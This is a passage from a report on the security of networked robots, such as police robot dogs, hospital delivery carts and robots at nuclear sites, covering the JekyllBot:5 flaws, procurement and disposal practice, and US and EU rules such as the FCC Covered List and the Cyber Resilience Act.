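Armed forces also buy cheaper robots. According to The Wire China's *While Politicians Fret, Unitree Is Selling Robots Across America*, the US Army has agreed to buy four Unitree robot dogs since 2023, for more than $60,000 in total. It justified one purchase by saying that its research laboratory needed the robot's unusual movement abilities. Ukraine uses robots in combat, and in April 2026 its forces captured a Russian position using only unmanned machines. Recorded Future calls this the first recorded case in that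 war.

Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* confirms that the British nuclear site uses the robot dog Spot. A customised Spot first worked in a highly radioactive area there in 2023–24. In 2025 an operator controlled one from outside the site boundary, over networks that World Nuclear News' *Remotely operated robot deployed at Sellafield* describes as highly secure. The company now plans routine use but doesn't say how many robots it has. Its next steps include stronger cyber security, more remote control and new links to other digital systems. The last two would enlarge the attack surface, so the plan for stronger security doesn't necessarily mean that the present robots are unsafe. In Scotland, Dounreay's *Robotic 'dogs' arrive on site* announces a "pack" of Spots at another nuclear site.

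New York's police robots have had the closest official scrutiny. In *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), the New York City Department of Investigation examined Spot, which the police call Digidog, and the K5, a 398-pound (181 kg) wheeled security robot that patrolled Times Square subway station at night.

Nottinghamshire Police tested a robot dog in 2025, but its manufacturer is unconfirmed. Jacques (2025), in *Nottinghamshire Police firearms officers trial ‘revolutionary’ robot dog*, describes a 12-week trial that began in August 2025 with money from the Office of the Chief Scientific Adviser. BBC's *Police test robot dog for potential UK rollout* gives a price of £24,000 per robot. Neither report names a manufacturer, but BeyondMachines' security advisory, *Command Injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree Robots*, states that the robots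 are Unitree's. The BBC credits a designer, Nathan Wallace, and the police called the robot a prototype. The advisory may still be right, because a designer can mount his own sensors on a bought robot. The manufacturer matters because UniPwn became public in about the fourth week of the trial. If the robot was a Go2 or a B2, anyone within Bluetooth range could have taken it over during a firearms exercise.

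| Institution | Robot | Task | Number | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts State Police | Spot | Armed standoffs, chemical accidents | 2 | Operator's tablet |
| St. Petersburg police, Florida | Spot | Support for the SWAT team | 1 | Long-range radio from a reseller |
| New York police | Spot | Scouting dangerous places | 2 | Operator's tablet |
| New York police, until February 2024 | Knightscope K5 | Station patrol | 1 | 4G mobile network |
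| Topeka police, Kansas | Unitree dogs | Going in before officers | 3 | Not stated |
| Nottinghamshire Police | Maker not named | Trial for sieges and searches | 1 prototype | Remote control, 1 km range |
| Western Australia Police | Spot | Bomb response | 1 | Not stated |
| US Army | Unitree dogs | Research, in at least one case | 4 | Not stated |
| Sellafield | Spot | 3D scans, radiation measurements | Not stated | Secured network |
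| Hospitals | Aethon TUG | Deliveries | More than 150 hospitals | Wi-Fi and a central server |

The last column has the most gaps. Some institutions may have good reason not to disclose their robots' connections, but one that has never recorded them can't protect them.

### JekyllBot:5

The TUG, made by the American company Aethon, is a motorised cart that carries medicines, meals and laboratory samples through a hospital by itself. It calls lifts and opens doors, and a central server directs the fleet. In December 2021, Asher Brass of Cynerio, a company that sells cybersecurity to hospitals, noticed odd network traffic at a customer's hospital. The traffic seemed to come from the lifts, but according to Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022), it led to the TUG server, which showed maps of the hospital and pictures from the robots' cameras without requiring a login. Cynerio found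 five flaws and named them JekyllBot:5.

| Flaw | What was missing | What an outsider gained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-1070 | A check on who was sending orders | Control of the robots | 9.8 |
| CVE-2022-1066 | A permission check on user accounts | New administrator accounts, and power to delete others | 8.2 |
| CVE-2022-26423 | A permission check on stored passwords | The passwords in scrambled form | 8.2 |
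| CVE-2022-27494, CVE-2022-1059 | A filter for code in two pages of the control console | A way to attack the computers of staff who opened them | 7.6 each |

The security checks ran in the user's browser instead of on the server. An attacker controls his own browser, so he could skip them. Closing the web page to outsiders didn't help much, because the server had a separate channel that accepted robot commands from anyone who could reach it.

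According to IT Brew's *JekyllBot5 could have allowed hackers to take over hospital robots* (2022), an attacker could steer the robots, make them ride lifts, watch through their cameras, open their medicine drawers, delete staff accounts, and even alter the account that Aethon used for remote access.

Accounts differ on how far the researchers went. Brass told IT Brew that he never tried to exploit the flaws, but Cynerio's report describes commands that its researchers sent to robots. The report also says that they could have controlled robots in other hospitals from their laboratory. The researchers did not try most of the dangerous actions.

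Cynerio also warned that attackers could read medical records, while Aethon's chief executive said the system handled no sensitive data. Both claims seem too strong. The technical part of Cynerio's report documents live photos, maps and passwords, but no medical records. As for Aethon's claim, a photo of a patient in a hospital corridor is surely sensitive data.

The number of hospitals at risk depends on whether the attacker is already on a hospital's network. Aethon said its robots worked in more than 150 hospitals, including 37 run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, while Cynerio put the number in the hundreds. UPMC, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, used them at several sites, according to WITF's *Autonomous robots used at UPMC and other hospitals* (2022). Every server older than version 24 had the flaws, but an attacker usually had to get onto the hospital's network first. Cynerio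 found only "several" hospitals whose servers anyone could reach over the internet, one of which Brass found through a Google search. The robots don't need their servers to be open to the internet, but some hospitals set them up that way, according to CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*.

Cynerio reported the flaws through CISA, and Aethon fixed them before anyone published the details. According to CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, version 24 of the software corrects the flaws, and Aethon checked the firewalls and updated the systems at every site. At some hospitals the company also had to replace the robots' firmware and update their operating system, according to Cynerio (2022). On 13 April 2022, a day after Cynerio's announcement, the US health department passed CISA's advice on to hospitals in HHS's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* (2022).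 Aethon says nobody used the flaws in an attack.

Aethon could do this because it knew where its robots were. A maker that sells through resellers may not have a complete list of owners. If it doesn't, each owner has to find out about a flaw and fix it without help.

### Robots missing from the inventory

IT departments often keep track of computers through a small program on each machine that reports installed software and any signs of attack. Cynerio thinks TUG robots probably can't run such a program, so they may appear in the inventory only if somebody enters them by hand. The open server at Cynerio's customer suggests that nobody there was watching this part of the network, but that is an inference, because the hospital is anonymous and its records aren't public.

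The evidence from New York is firmer, though it comes from a register of surveillance equipment, not an IT inventory. The police covered Digidog under their policy for "situational awareness cameras". But the two robots they bought in 2023 also have arms that can open doors, and the police bought a gas detector and a laser scanner that makes 3D maps. None of the published policies mentioned the detector or the scanner. For the K5, the register referred to the wrong policy. The police argue that one policy can cover several devices with similar technology. That may be a defensible reading of the city's law, but an administrator who sees "camera" in a list won't realize that the entry includes a robot that can open doors.

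To close this gap, an institution can list every robot, controller, charging station and fleet server, with its software version, radios and a named owner. Comparing this list with a network scan may reveal machines that nobody reported. The scan will miss robots with their own mobile connection, such as the K5, so the institution can also check the finance department's records of invoices and SIM cards.

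Rented and borrowed robots are even easier to miss, because they may bypass the normal purchasing process. New York's police leased their first Digidog under a September 2020 agreement. The Star's *The New York Police Department is in the dog house* (2021) reported that the city's comptroller later said the police hadn't properly notified the city. The inspector general found that the police's published policy hadn't disclosed that another company owned the robot. The police introduced the K5 as a pilot project, and the only record of it they gave the auditors was a deployment plan dated two weeks after the patrols began.

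A supplier's staff may also have administrator accounts on the robots. Createc supplies and maintains the robots at Sellafield, and Dounreay arranged for a Createc employee to work on site and lead the first projects. Both arrangements are public and probably sensible for such specialised machines, but the institution has to know which outsiders can log in. It should review leases, trials and loans in the same way as purchases, and the contract should name every account the supplier keeps.

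### Cheap robots get less scrutiny

In 2025, police in Topeka, Kansas, paid $5,360 for their first Unitree robot dog and $4,625.50 each for two more. The Los Angeles police's Spot robot cost $277,918, about 52 times as much as Topeka's first. A Topeka police spokesman told The Wire China that other companies had much better products but that the force couldn't afford them. Police in Pullman, Washington, and Port St. Lucie, Florida, also bought Unitree dogs.

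Expensive robots attract scrutiny from city councils. The Los Angeles City Council approved its Spot on condition that the police report every quarter on where and why they used it. In Wichita, Kansas, councillors debated for weeks before approving one $340,000 robot by four votes to three, according to *Kan. City OKs $340K Robot Dog for Police After Narrow Council Vote*. They also required a deployment policy and data on its use. A $5,000 robot probably needs no council vote in many cities, although it too has cameras, microphones and radios. This is inferred from the prices and is not documented for Topeka.

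National rules did not prevent these purchases. Since 2020, US law has barred the military and recipients of defence grants from buying telecoms equipment from certain Chinese companies. Unitree wasn't on that list when Topeka bought its robots, and a procurement lawyer told The Wire China that he hadn't seen the rule enforced against any company that wasn't named. The rule didn't apply to a city spending its own money. A Senate bill of March 2026 would stop federal money from paying for ground robots made by companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, according to FDD's *As Chinese Robotics Industry Surges, Senate Considers Limited Federal Procurement Ban* (2026). Without waiting for such laws, a city can adopt one written rule on suppliers that applies regardless of the robot's price or who pays for it.

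### Radios left on and data left behind

Public institutions may overlook the radio used to set up a robot, which can stay on for years even if it is needed for only a few minutes. BeyondMachines advises owners of Unitree robots to switch Bluetooth off except during setup. No audit seems to have measured how many public bodies do this, so it is an inference that they overlook it. The CJTTEC guide gives the inference some support, because it describes Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile links to robot dogs but has no advice about switching any of them off.

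When a robot is delivered, a technician can list all its radios, switch off those the job doesn't require, and check with an ordinary phone that the robot no longer appears in a Bluetooth search. The technician should repeat this after every update, in case the update restores the factory settings.

Institutions may also not know what data a supplier holds. According to New York's policy, the police keep no video or sound from these devices, except the K5's, which they keep for 30 days. The policy doesn't cover 3D scans, infrared images or gas readings, so the inspector general couldn't assess whether the police shared such data with outsiders. The Los Angeles police, by contrast, say that their Spot encrypts its transmissions and sends nothing to third parties, and that they archive its recordings under their normal rules for evidence. Neither case shows that a supplier kept police maps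 or video, but New York's public documents don't rule it out.

Repairs are a less obvious way for data to leave an institution. The Western Australian police bought a Spot robot through a local reseller, but had to send it back to Boston Dynamics' headquarters after a series of faults, including leg problems that made it fall over. A robot sent for repair takes its stored maps, recordings and Wi-Fi passwords with it unless somebody removes them first. There is no sign that anything leaked in this case. An institution can prevent such a leak by recording where it stores each kind of data and when it deletes that data, and by erasing a robot's storage before shipping it. If the robot is too broken to erase, a technician may be able to remove the storage.

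The same precautions apply when an institution gives up a robot permanently. In 2021, after public protests, New York's police ended their contract with Boston Dynamics and returned the leased robot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *See Spot spy?* (2022). No public record seems to show whether anyone erased its data first. There also appears to be no documented case of a second-hand robot exposing a public body's data, so this risk is an inference from what robots store and how they pass between users.

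If the police sell a robot, the buyer might find a plan of a police station in its memory, and the police account might still be able to control it. Erasing the storage removes the plan, but the police must also unlink the robot from their cloud account and change any network password stored on it. A retired robot needs the same steps even if nobody sells it. The K5 reportedly went into an empty shop in the subway station after its pilot, and the police said they had no plans to use it again.

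### Who installs the updates?

The CJTTEC guide ends with a list of questions for police forces to answer before they adopt a robot dog. They cover the community, the law, training, money, who may use the robot and who can see its data. None of them mentions security updates, known flaws, disposal or the IT department. The guide is otherwise careful, and even warns that people share advice on social media about hacking a robot's Wi-Fi. Since even this guide leaves out updates, a busy police force could easily overlook them.

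In New York, the published policy makes the supervisors of officers who use a device responsible for its security. A technical unit inspects Digidog twice a week to test its functions and check that its batteries are charged, but the police have never put this procedure in writing. They also have no written rules specific to Digidog to prevent misuse. The policy allows only the Chief of Department, the force's top uniformed officer, to authorise its use, but the unit's guide doesn't mention this. None of these arrangements makes clear who would install an urgent update.

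A police robot dog may also be switched off most of the time. By May 2024, New York had used Digidogs only five times. A robot that is switched off can't download updates, and on Spot an administrator has to upload them anyway. No public source seems to list the software versions that police robots run, so nobody outside the forces can tell how many are out of date. The twice-weekly inspection would be a good time to check whether the installed version is the latest, which should take only a minute or two.

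Sometimes no patch is available, as with the Vision 60's flaws. BeyondMachines reports that Unitree told researchers that fixing the UniPwn flaws could take quarters or years, although it announced most of the fixes much sooner. While a robot has no patch, somebody must have the authority to take it out of service.

Recorded Future recommends keeping a register of known flaws for each robot model and preparing a plan for removing the whole fleet, with an estimate of what the downtime would cost. For a hospital, the plan includes who will carry medicines if the carts stop. IT staff can best track new flaws, while guards or nurses know when they can spare the robot. The institution should therefore name one person to make the final decision, and a deputy for nights and holidays.

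### A city buys two robot dogs

The City of Portland bought a Spot robot dog for about $150,000 in November 2024 with a grant from FEMA, the US emergency management agency. Honolulu's police spent $150,000 of federal pandemic relief on a robot dog, according to Civil Beat's *Honolulu Police Spent $150,000 In CARES Funds On A Robot Dog* (2021). If a city's bomb squad won a $300,000 grant for two robot dogs, two Spots at Portland's price would use up the whole grant, while two Unitree dogs at Topeka's latest price would cost $9,251.

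The purchase could go wrong through a series of reasonable decisions. The grant has a deadline, so the squad orders from a reseller that can deliver quickly. The reseller's technician connects the robots to the police station's Wi-Fi and leaves Bluetooth on in case he has to come back. The invoice goes to the grants office, so the IT department never hears about the robots. A year later, researchers publish a serious flaw, and the maker warns only the reseller. Eventually the squad sells one robot, with a plan of the courthouse still in its memory, to a private security company.

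The questions below would have stopped this at several points. The city should ask the supplier or its own staff all of them before ordering, while it can still back out, and repeat the later ones at the stage shown. If any answer matches the last column, the city should not buy the robot. If such an answer emerges only later, the city should not pay for, use or part with the robot until the problem is solved.

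| Stage | Question | Answer that should stop the city |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Which flaws in this model are public, and which version fixes each? | A stranger can take control, and there is no fix |
| Before purchase | Until what date will the maker supply security updates, and who pays once the grant runs out? | No date in writing, or no budget |
| Before purchase | What data leaves the robot, where does it go, and can we switch this off? | The supplier doesn't know or won't say |
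| Before purchase | Who else can log in to the robot, update it or shut it down? | The supplier won't list its accounts |
| Before purchase | Do the grant's conditions allow this maker? | No, or no written reply yet |
| At acceptance | Does the robot work with unneeded radios off and on its own separate network? | It needs an open setup radio or the station's main network |
| At acceptance | Has every factory password gone? | Any password that other customers share |
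| At acceptance | Can a person stop the robot if the tablet loses its connection? | Only through the app |
| At acceptance | Who in the squad and in IT has signed for it? | One of the two names is missing |
| In use | Who checked for new flaws this month, and which version is installed? | Nobody knows |
| In use | Can the duty officer take both robots offline without the supplier? | No |
| At disposal | How do we erase the robot, and what proof do we get? | The supplier has no procedure |
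| At disposal | Have we closed its accounts and changed the passwords it knew? | Not yet |

Based on public information, the Vision 60 would fail the question about known flaws unless Ghost Robotics shows in writing that it has fixed them. Unitree's Go2 EDU might also fail, because Laflamme expects the flaw in its internal messages to remain in that version.

Spot does better on paper, with signed updates and a remote connection that customers can block. But according to CJTTEC, the sales contract gives Boston Dynamics the right to shut a Spot down remotely if the customer arms it. A bomb squad that doesn't plan to arm its robots is unlikely to be affected by this clause. It should still ask how the shutdown works and whether it works when the remote connection is blocked, because an attacker who gained control of it could stop the robot in the middle of a siege.

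## What do laws ban or require?

Governments can regulate robots by where they are made, who makes them, or how well they resist attack. The US mostly regulates by origin, while the European Union sets security duties for every maker. A robot can satisfy one kind of rule and fail the other, so its legal status may not show whether a stranger could take it over.

### The Covered List decision of 28 July 2026

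Most devices that emit radio waves need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, before anyone can import or sell them. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List is not eligible. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list, a day after a group of executive agencies sent it a finding that these robots endanger national security. The FCC has to act on such findings. The agencies warned of dependence on foreign suppliers and of attackers who could spy through the robots or take control of them.

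Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* sets out the definition. It applies to a robot that

- moves on the ground and works at a distance from its operator
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station
- has a sensor that perceives its surroundings
- has a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second
- runs on software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

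Robot dogs and humanoids clearly qualify. According to The National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, the FCC confirmed in later guidance that ordinary robot vacuums and lawnmowers also qualify. The agencies' evidence for their finding includes what is evidently the DJI Romo flaw.

The definition excludes connected cars, trains, drones (which have their own entry on the list), underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms. A hospital's delivery cart is therefore probably covered, but a surgical robot isn't. The exclusions don't depend on how secure the machines are. For example, the decision leaves out industrial arms like those from Universal Robots, which had a flaw that let strangers run commands without logging in.

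### What counts as foreign

The list does not cover a robot that is a "domestic end product" under the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing. To qualify, the robot must be manufactured in the US, and American components must make up more than 65% of the cost of all its components, or more than 75% if it is delivered in 2029 or later. If a company in Ohio assembles a robot from $10,000 worth of components and $6,000 worth are American, the robot counts as foreign. The American components would have to cost more than $6,500, or more than $7,500 for delivery in 2029 or later.

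Parts from allied countries don't count as American, according to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The FCC's ban also covers robots that an American company makes in Canada or Japan. But it may not cover robots that a foreign company builds in the US from mostly American parts, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*.

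The test ignores where a robot's software was written. A robot assembled in Ohio could run software and receive updates from Shenzhen without counting as foreign. This is a serious gap for someone worried about remote control by another government, because where the updates come from matters much more than where the frame and battery were made.

Under a separate rule, the FCC has refused since 13 October 2026 to authorise certain devices with chips or other "logic-bearing" parts from companies named on the Covered List, such as Huawei. However, The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) explains that this rule covers a robot maker's parts only if the list names that maker separately. The list doesn't name Unitree, whose new robots are covered only because of where they are made. An American maker could therefore still use Unitree's motors, which run their own firmware, if enough of the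 robot's other parts were American.

### What the decision leaves alone

According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the decision applies only to new models. Owners may keep their robots, and shops may continue to import and sell models the FCC had already authorised. The decision also doesn't affect purchases or use by the federal government, an odd exception for a measure based on national security. It leaves those purchases to other laws.

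According to the law firm Akin's analysis *Foreign-Produced Power Inverters And Advanced Robotic Devices Added To FCC's Covered List*, new procedures would also let the FCC restrict imports and marketing of older models, and the agency has proposed doing so for some drones.

The July decision would have made it illegal to patch robots already in American homes and workplaces, because rules that took effect in December 2025 ban anyone from modifying equipment on the Covered List, even if the FCC authorised it earlier. The FCC prevented this on the same day. Its *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least 1 January 2029.

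The FCC's waiver lets robot updates continue, which seems right for most owners. A maker's power to change a robot after the sale is one of the main reasons for distrusting foreign suppliers, but a robot that nobody can update remains vulnerable to anyone who reads about its flaws. If the FCC lets the waiver lapse in 2029, many robots could still be in use without legal access to patches. It may well extend the waiver, as it did with those for drones and routers in May 2026.

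Hardware changes need separate permission, so a flaw in a circuit board could be harder to fix legally than one in software. On 22 October 2026 the FCC gave Intel the first such waiver for robots, which lets the company modify automated vehicles in its factories for a year. The nature of the changes is confidential.

### Conditional approvals

A maker can also ask the Pentagon to exempt a robot, or a whole class of robots, from the list. Applicants must disclose their owners and suppliers and present a plan for moving production to the US, including how many people they will hire, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest. A company officer must certify the application. The Pentagon accepts applications only until 1 January 2028, and its decision is final.

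The first approvals went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robot lawnmowers, on 9 September 2026 and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots, on 18 September. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* reports that neither approval has an expiry date, although the companies must keep to their production plans and the Pentagon can vet the products again. By 26 October, four American companies and one South Korean company also had approvals, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026).

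The number of American companies affected shows how far the rule reaches beyond China. By contrast, the US Commerce Department's earlier rule on connected cars applied only to vehicles with links to China or Russia and gave makers several years to adapt.

Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*, a think tank's commentary, calls the decision primarily a security measure but welcomes the protected market it creates for American makers. The approval process supports the point about market protection. A promise to hire 200 people in Texas reduces US dependence on foreign suppliers, one of the two stated risks, but it does not stop a stranger from logging in to a robot. The Pentagon may also test the robots' security, but the law firms' accounts of the process mainly describe disclosures and production plans.

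### The American Security Robotics Act as drafted

The Covered List does not stop federal agencies from buying foreign robots. A bill by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, would restrict the agencies based on who made the robot. The draft text, the U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026), covers ground robots that a "covered foreign entity" manufactured or assembled. Such an entity is a company based in a covered nation (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), a company that the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security finds to be under such a nation's influence or control, or a subsidiary or affiliate of either.

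The bill contains three bans:

| What it would ban | Who is affected | When it would start |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a covered robot | Federal executive agencies | When the bill becomes law |
| Operating one, including through a contractor | Federal executive agencies | One year later |
| Using federal money to buy one, or in connection with operating one | Anyone who receives the money | One year later |

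The second ban would stop an agency from hiring a security firm that patrols its building with Chinese robot dogs. The third would affect many organizations outside the federal government, because universities, police forces and hospitals all receive federal grants. It would probably affect universities, research institutions and individual developers most, because they are Unitree's main customers for humanoids.

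The bill treats a robot's payload and controller as part of the robot. It doesn't specify how to classify an American robot that carries a Chinese camera or is controlled from a Chinese tablet. The robot as a whole would presumably still count as American, but an agency's lawyers might disagree.

The Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State and Justice could claim exemptions if buying or using the robot is in the national interest. In addition, either the purchase or use would have to be solely for research, testing, counter-terrorism, criminal investigation or similar work, or the robot would have to be one that can no longer exchange data with a covered company and poses no cybersecurity risk to national security.

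Reuters' *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026) describes the research exemption as applying only if the robot can't exchange data with China. In the draft, either a research purpose or the inability to exchange data with China is enough. An army laboratory could therefore study a Unitree robot that is still connected to its maker, for example to find out what data it sends. But NASA and the Department of Energy, which runs many of the national laboratories, have no exemption and couldn't buy one even for a security test.

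### What a city could still buy

Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears* notes that the bill doesn't ban Chinese robots for consumers or private companies. The bill also doesn't stop a city from buying one with its own money. The table shows what different buyers could do with a Unitree robot under the Covered List and under the bill. Grant conditions, state laws and a city's own rules may be stricter.

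| Buyer | Model authorised before 28 July 2026 | New model without approval | If the bill became law as drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | Can buy it | Can't normally buy it in the US | No change |
| City with its own money | Can buy it | Can't normally buy it in the US | No change |
| City with a federal grant | Can buy it | Can't normally buy it in the US | Couldn't use the grant, starting one year later |
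| Federal agency outside the Pentagon | Covered List doesn't prevent it | Covered List doesn't prevent it | Couldn't buy it unless exempt |

Topeka's police could thus buy $5,000 robot dogs again if the model is an older one and the city pays. But the bill also bans using federal money "in connection with the operation" of such a robot, a phrase the draft doesn't define. If a federal grant paid for the handler's training or a replacement battery, the city might break the law with a robot it had bought legally.

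A city that relied on a grant, as Portland did for its Spot, would have to choose another maker. It could still choose an American robot with known flaws, because the bill doesn't require robots to be secure.

### Where the bills stand

On 5 December 2026 none of the robot measures in Congress was law.

The senators announced the American Security Robotics Act on 26 March 2026, and Representative Elise Stefanik announced a companion bill in the House the same day. There is no sign of later committee action on either bill. In June, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi offered almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, in U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It is unclear whether the House adopted it.

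The GUARD Act, sponsored by John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, targets the whole American market. A House subcommittee held a hearing focused on the bill in July, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, urged Congress to act before Chinese robots spread as Chinese drones had. His members could gain from a ban, but his argument for acting early is reasonable because robots are much harder to replace once factories depend on them.

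One part of the GUARD Act has advanced further in Congress than the rest. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026), the House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to begin determining whether Chinese robots should be banned nationwide. Six days after the House passed the bill, the FCC's decision shut new foreign models out of the market. The Pentagon's review could still affect existing models, or new ones if a later administration reversed the FCC's decision.

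The defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has its own robot ban in section 163. The section's heading describes a prohibition on buying and using humanoid robots "produced, developed, or controlled by foreign adversaries". *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) describes it as a ban on the military's use of Chinese robots. If the section covers only humanoid robots, as its heading suggests, it wouldn't apply to robot dogs, the Unitree machines the US Army is known to have bought.

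The House passed the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, after a dispute that had little to do with robots. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that most Democrats opposed the bill because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason.

By early December a compromise looked more likely. Federal funding was due to run out after 11 December, and lawmakers were discussing whether to include the defence bill in a package to extend that funding, according to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards such a package on 3 December. He said the defence bill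 had come together well enough to pass. Section 163 or the GUARD Act provision could still be left out of the final text. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### Unitree on the Pentagon's list, and China's own controls

In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of companies that it considers linked to China's military. This list is separate from the Covered List. It mainly restricts the Pentagon itself and doesn't stop anyone else from buying Unitree's robots. Under the defence act for 2024, the Pentagon may not sign contracts with listed companies from 30 June 2026, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their products through other firms either, with some exceptions. Until then, it might still be able to buy Unitree's robots legally through resellers, which supply many robot users.

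China is also restricting trade in robots, with export controls that take effect on 29 December 2026. These could give Beijing a legal way to withhold new machines and spare parts. The risk to foreign owners depends on which products need permission and how often officials refuse it.

### Security duties in Europe

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to most products that connect to a device or network, wherever they are made. Makers must not sell a product with known flaws that attackers can exploit. The product must have secure factory settings, guard against unauthorised access, and protect the integrity of its data, commands and programs. The act also covers the maker's cloud services if the product needs them to work.

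Many of the robots described earlier would have failed these requirements. The built-in keys behind UniPwn, the unprotected control link of the Vision 60 and the overly broad permissions in SharkNinja's cloud would be hard to justify. The act also requires makers to give researchers a way to report flaws, so Hypershell could no longer reply that it wasn't accepting vulnerability reports. Makers must normally supply security updates for at least five years, or longer if people are likely to use the product beyond that.

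These duties apply to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027, under the dates set when the act was adopted. Since 11 September 2026, makers have already had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in one of their products, including older ones. A researcher's demonstration on his own robot doesn't trigger this duty, so over time the reports could show how often criminals attack robots.

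Enforcement may be the weak point, because for most products the maker assesses its own compliance. A careless company could declare an insecure robot compliant. It would then risk a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but only if an authority examines the robot. The act exempts medical devices and products made exclusively for defence or national security, such as purpose-built military robots.

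The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, deals with the physical danger. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard, and the control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause one. Makers must protect safety-critical software, and the machine must record changes to it. These rules are meant to prevent attacks such as a forged message that disables a robot's collision detection. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the regulation excludes some public uses, in this case machinery specially designed for the military or police. It should still cover a general-purpose robot dog bought by a police force.

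The UK has a narrower law for consumer products, in force since April 2024. It bans default passwords that many devices share, and it requires makers to accept reports of security flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. The law generally doesn't cover machines sold only to businesses, so it would help the owner of a robot vacuum more than a hospital. The password ban might not apply to a robot that has no password at all.

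### Standards

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Since its 2025 edition, ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has covered cybersecurity where a security failure could affect safety. This partly fills the gap left by severity scores that ignore injury. But the standard may not cover other kinds of robots, such as a humanoid in a hotel lobby or a robot dog on patrol.

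IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, covers how a supplier develops software, what protections each component needs, and how an operator should run the whole system. It defines four security levels. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means, level 3 against sophisticated attackers who know industrial systems, and level 4 against those with extensive resources.

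A buyer who asks only for "IEC 62443 compliance" may therefore get much less than they expect. A certificate for the supplier's development process doesn't show that a particular robot has a login, and a robot at security level 1 isn't designed to resist a determined attacker. The contract has to name the part of the standard, the product and the security level.

### Two robots under the same rules

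Suppose an American company builds a robot dog in Ohio from mostly American parts, but the robot accepts commands from anyone on its Wi-Fi network. A foreign company makes a robot dog that requires a login, has cryptographic keys unique to each unit, and installs only signed updates. Both are new general-purpose models for professional use.

| Rule | American robot without a login | Well-secured foreign robot |
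|---|---|---|
| Covered List | Not covered | Barred unless the Pentagon approves it |
| American Security Robotics Act, as drafted | Federal agencies may buy it | Allowed if the maker is Swedish, barred for most agencies if it is Chinese |
| Machinery Regulation | Fails if a stranger could make it move dangerously | Should pass |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Fails | Should pass |
| IEC 62443, if the contract requires it | Fails any level that requires a login | Could pass |

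The American rules are wrong to judge robots by their origin. The agencies warn that networked robots give attackers ways to manipulate data and movement, but that is true of any networked robot, including American ones. The Romo case doesn't support a rule based on origin either, because SharkNinja, an American company, made a similar mistake.

The European rules could lead to the wrong decision about the second robot if its maker is under pressure from a government. An update written on an intelligence agency's orders would still carry the maker's valid signature, so the robot would install it. A security test can hardly measure this risk, while country of origin gives at least a crude estimate.

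The American Security Robotics Act comes closest to combining the two approaches, because it exempts robots that can't exchange data with their maker and pose no cybersecurity risk. The draft sets no technical test and lets the head of each agency decide which robots qualify. A robot cut off from its maker also can't download security fixes, so the agency would need someone to obtain each update, examine it and install it by hand.

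## Which defences work?

Most of the takeovers described so far were possible because the robots lacked controls that have been standard on office computers for years. In a survey of robot dogs, Sabouri rates defences that protect the radio link, the login and the updates as mature, but finds that most of those that detect attacks or false sensor readings have worked only in laboratories. Sabouri concludes that the most effective single step for any robot dog is to switch on and properly configure the authentication it already has. If a robot has no authentication, its owner has to rely on other controls until the maker adds it.

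### Keys and authenticated commands

If every robot has its own secret key, an attacker who takes one apart learns only that robot's key, not the key to a whole fleet as with the Hookii lawnmowers. But every system that can read the unique keys must also be secure. Unitree's own server, for example, decrypted the G1 EDU's keys for strangers.

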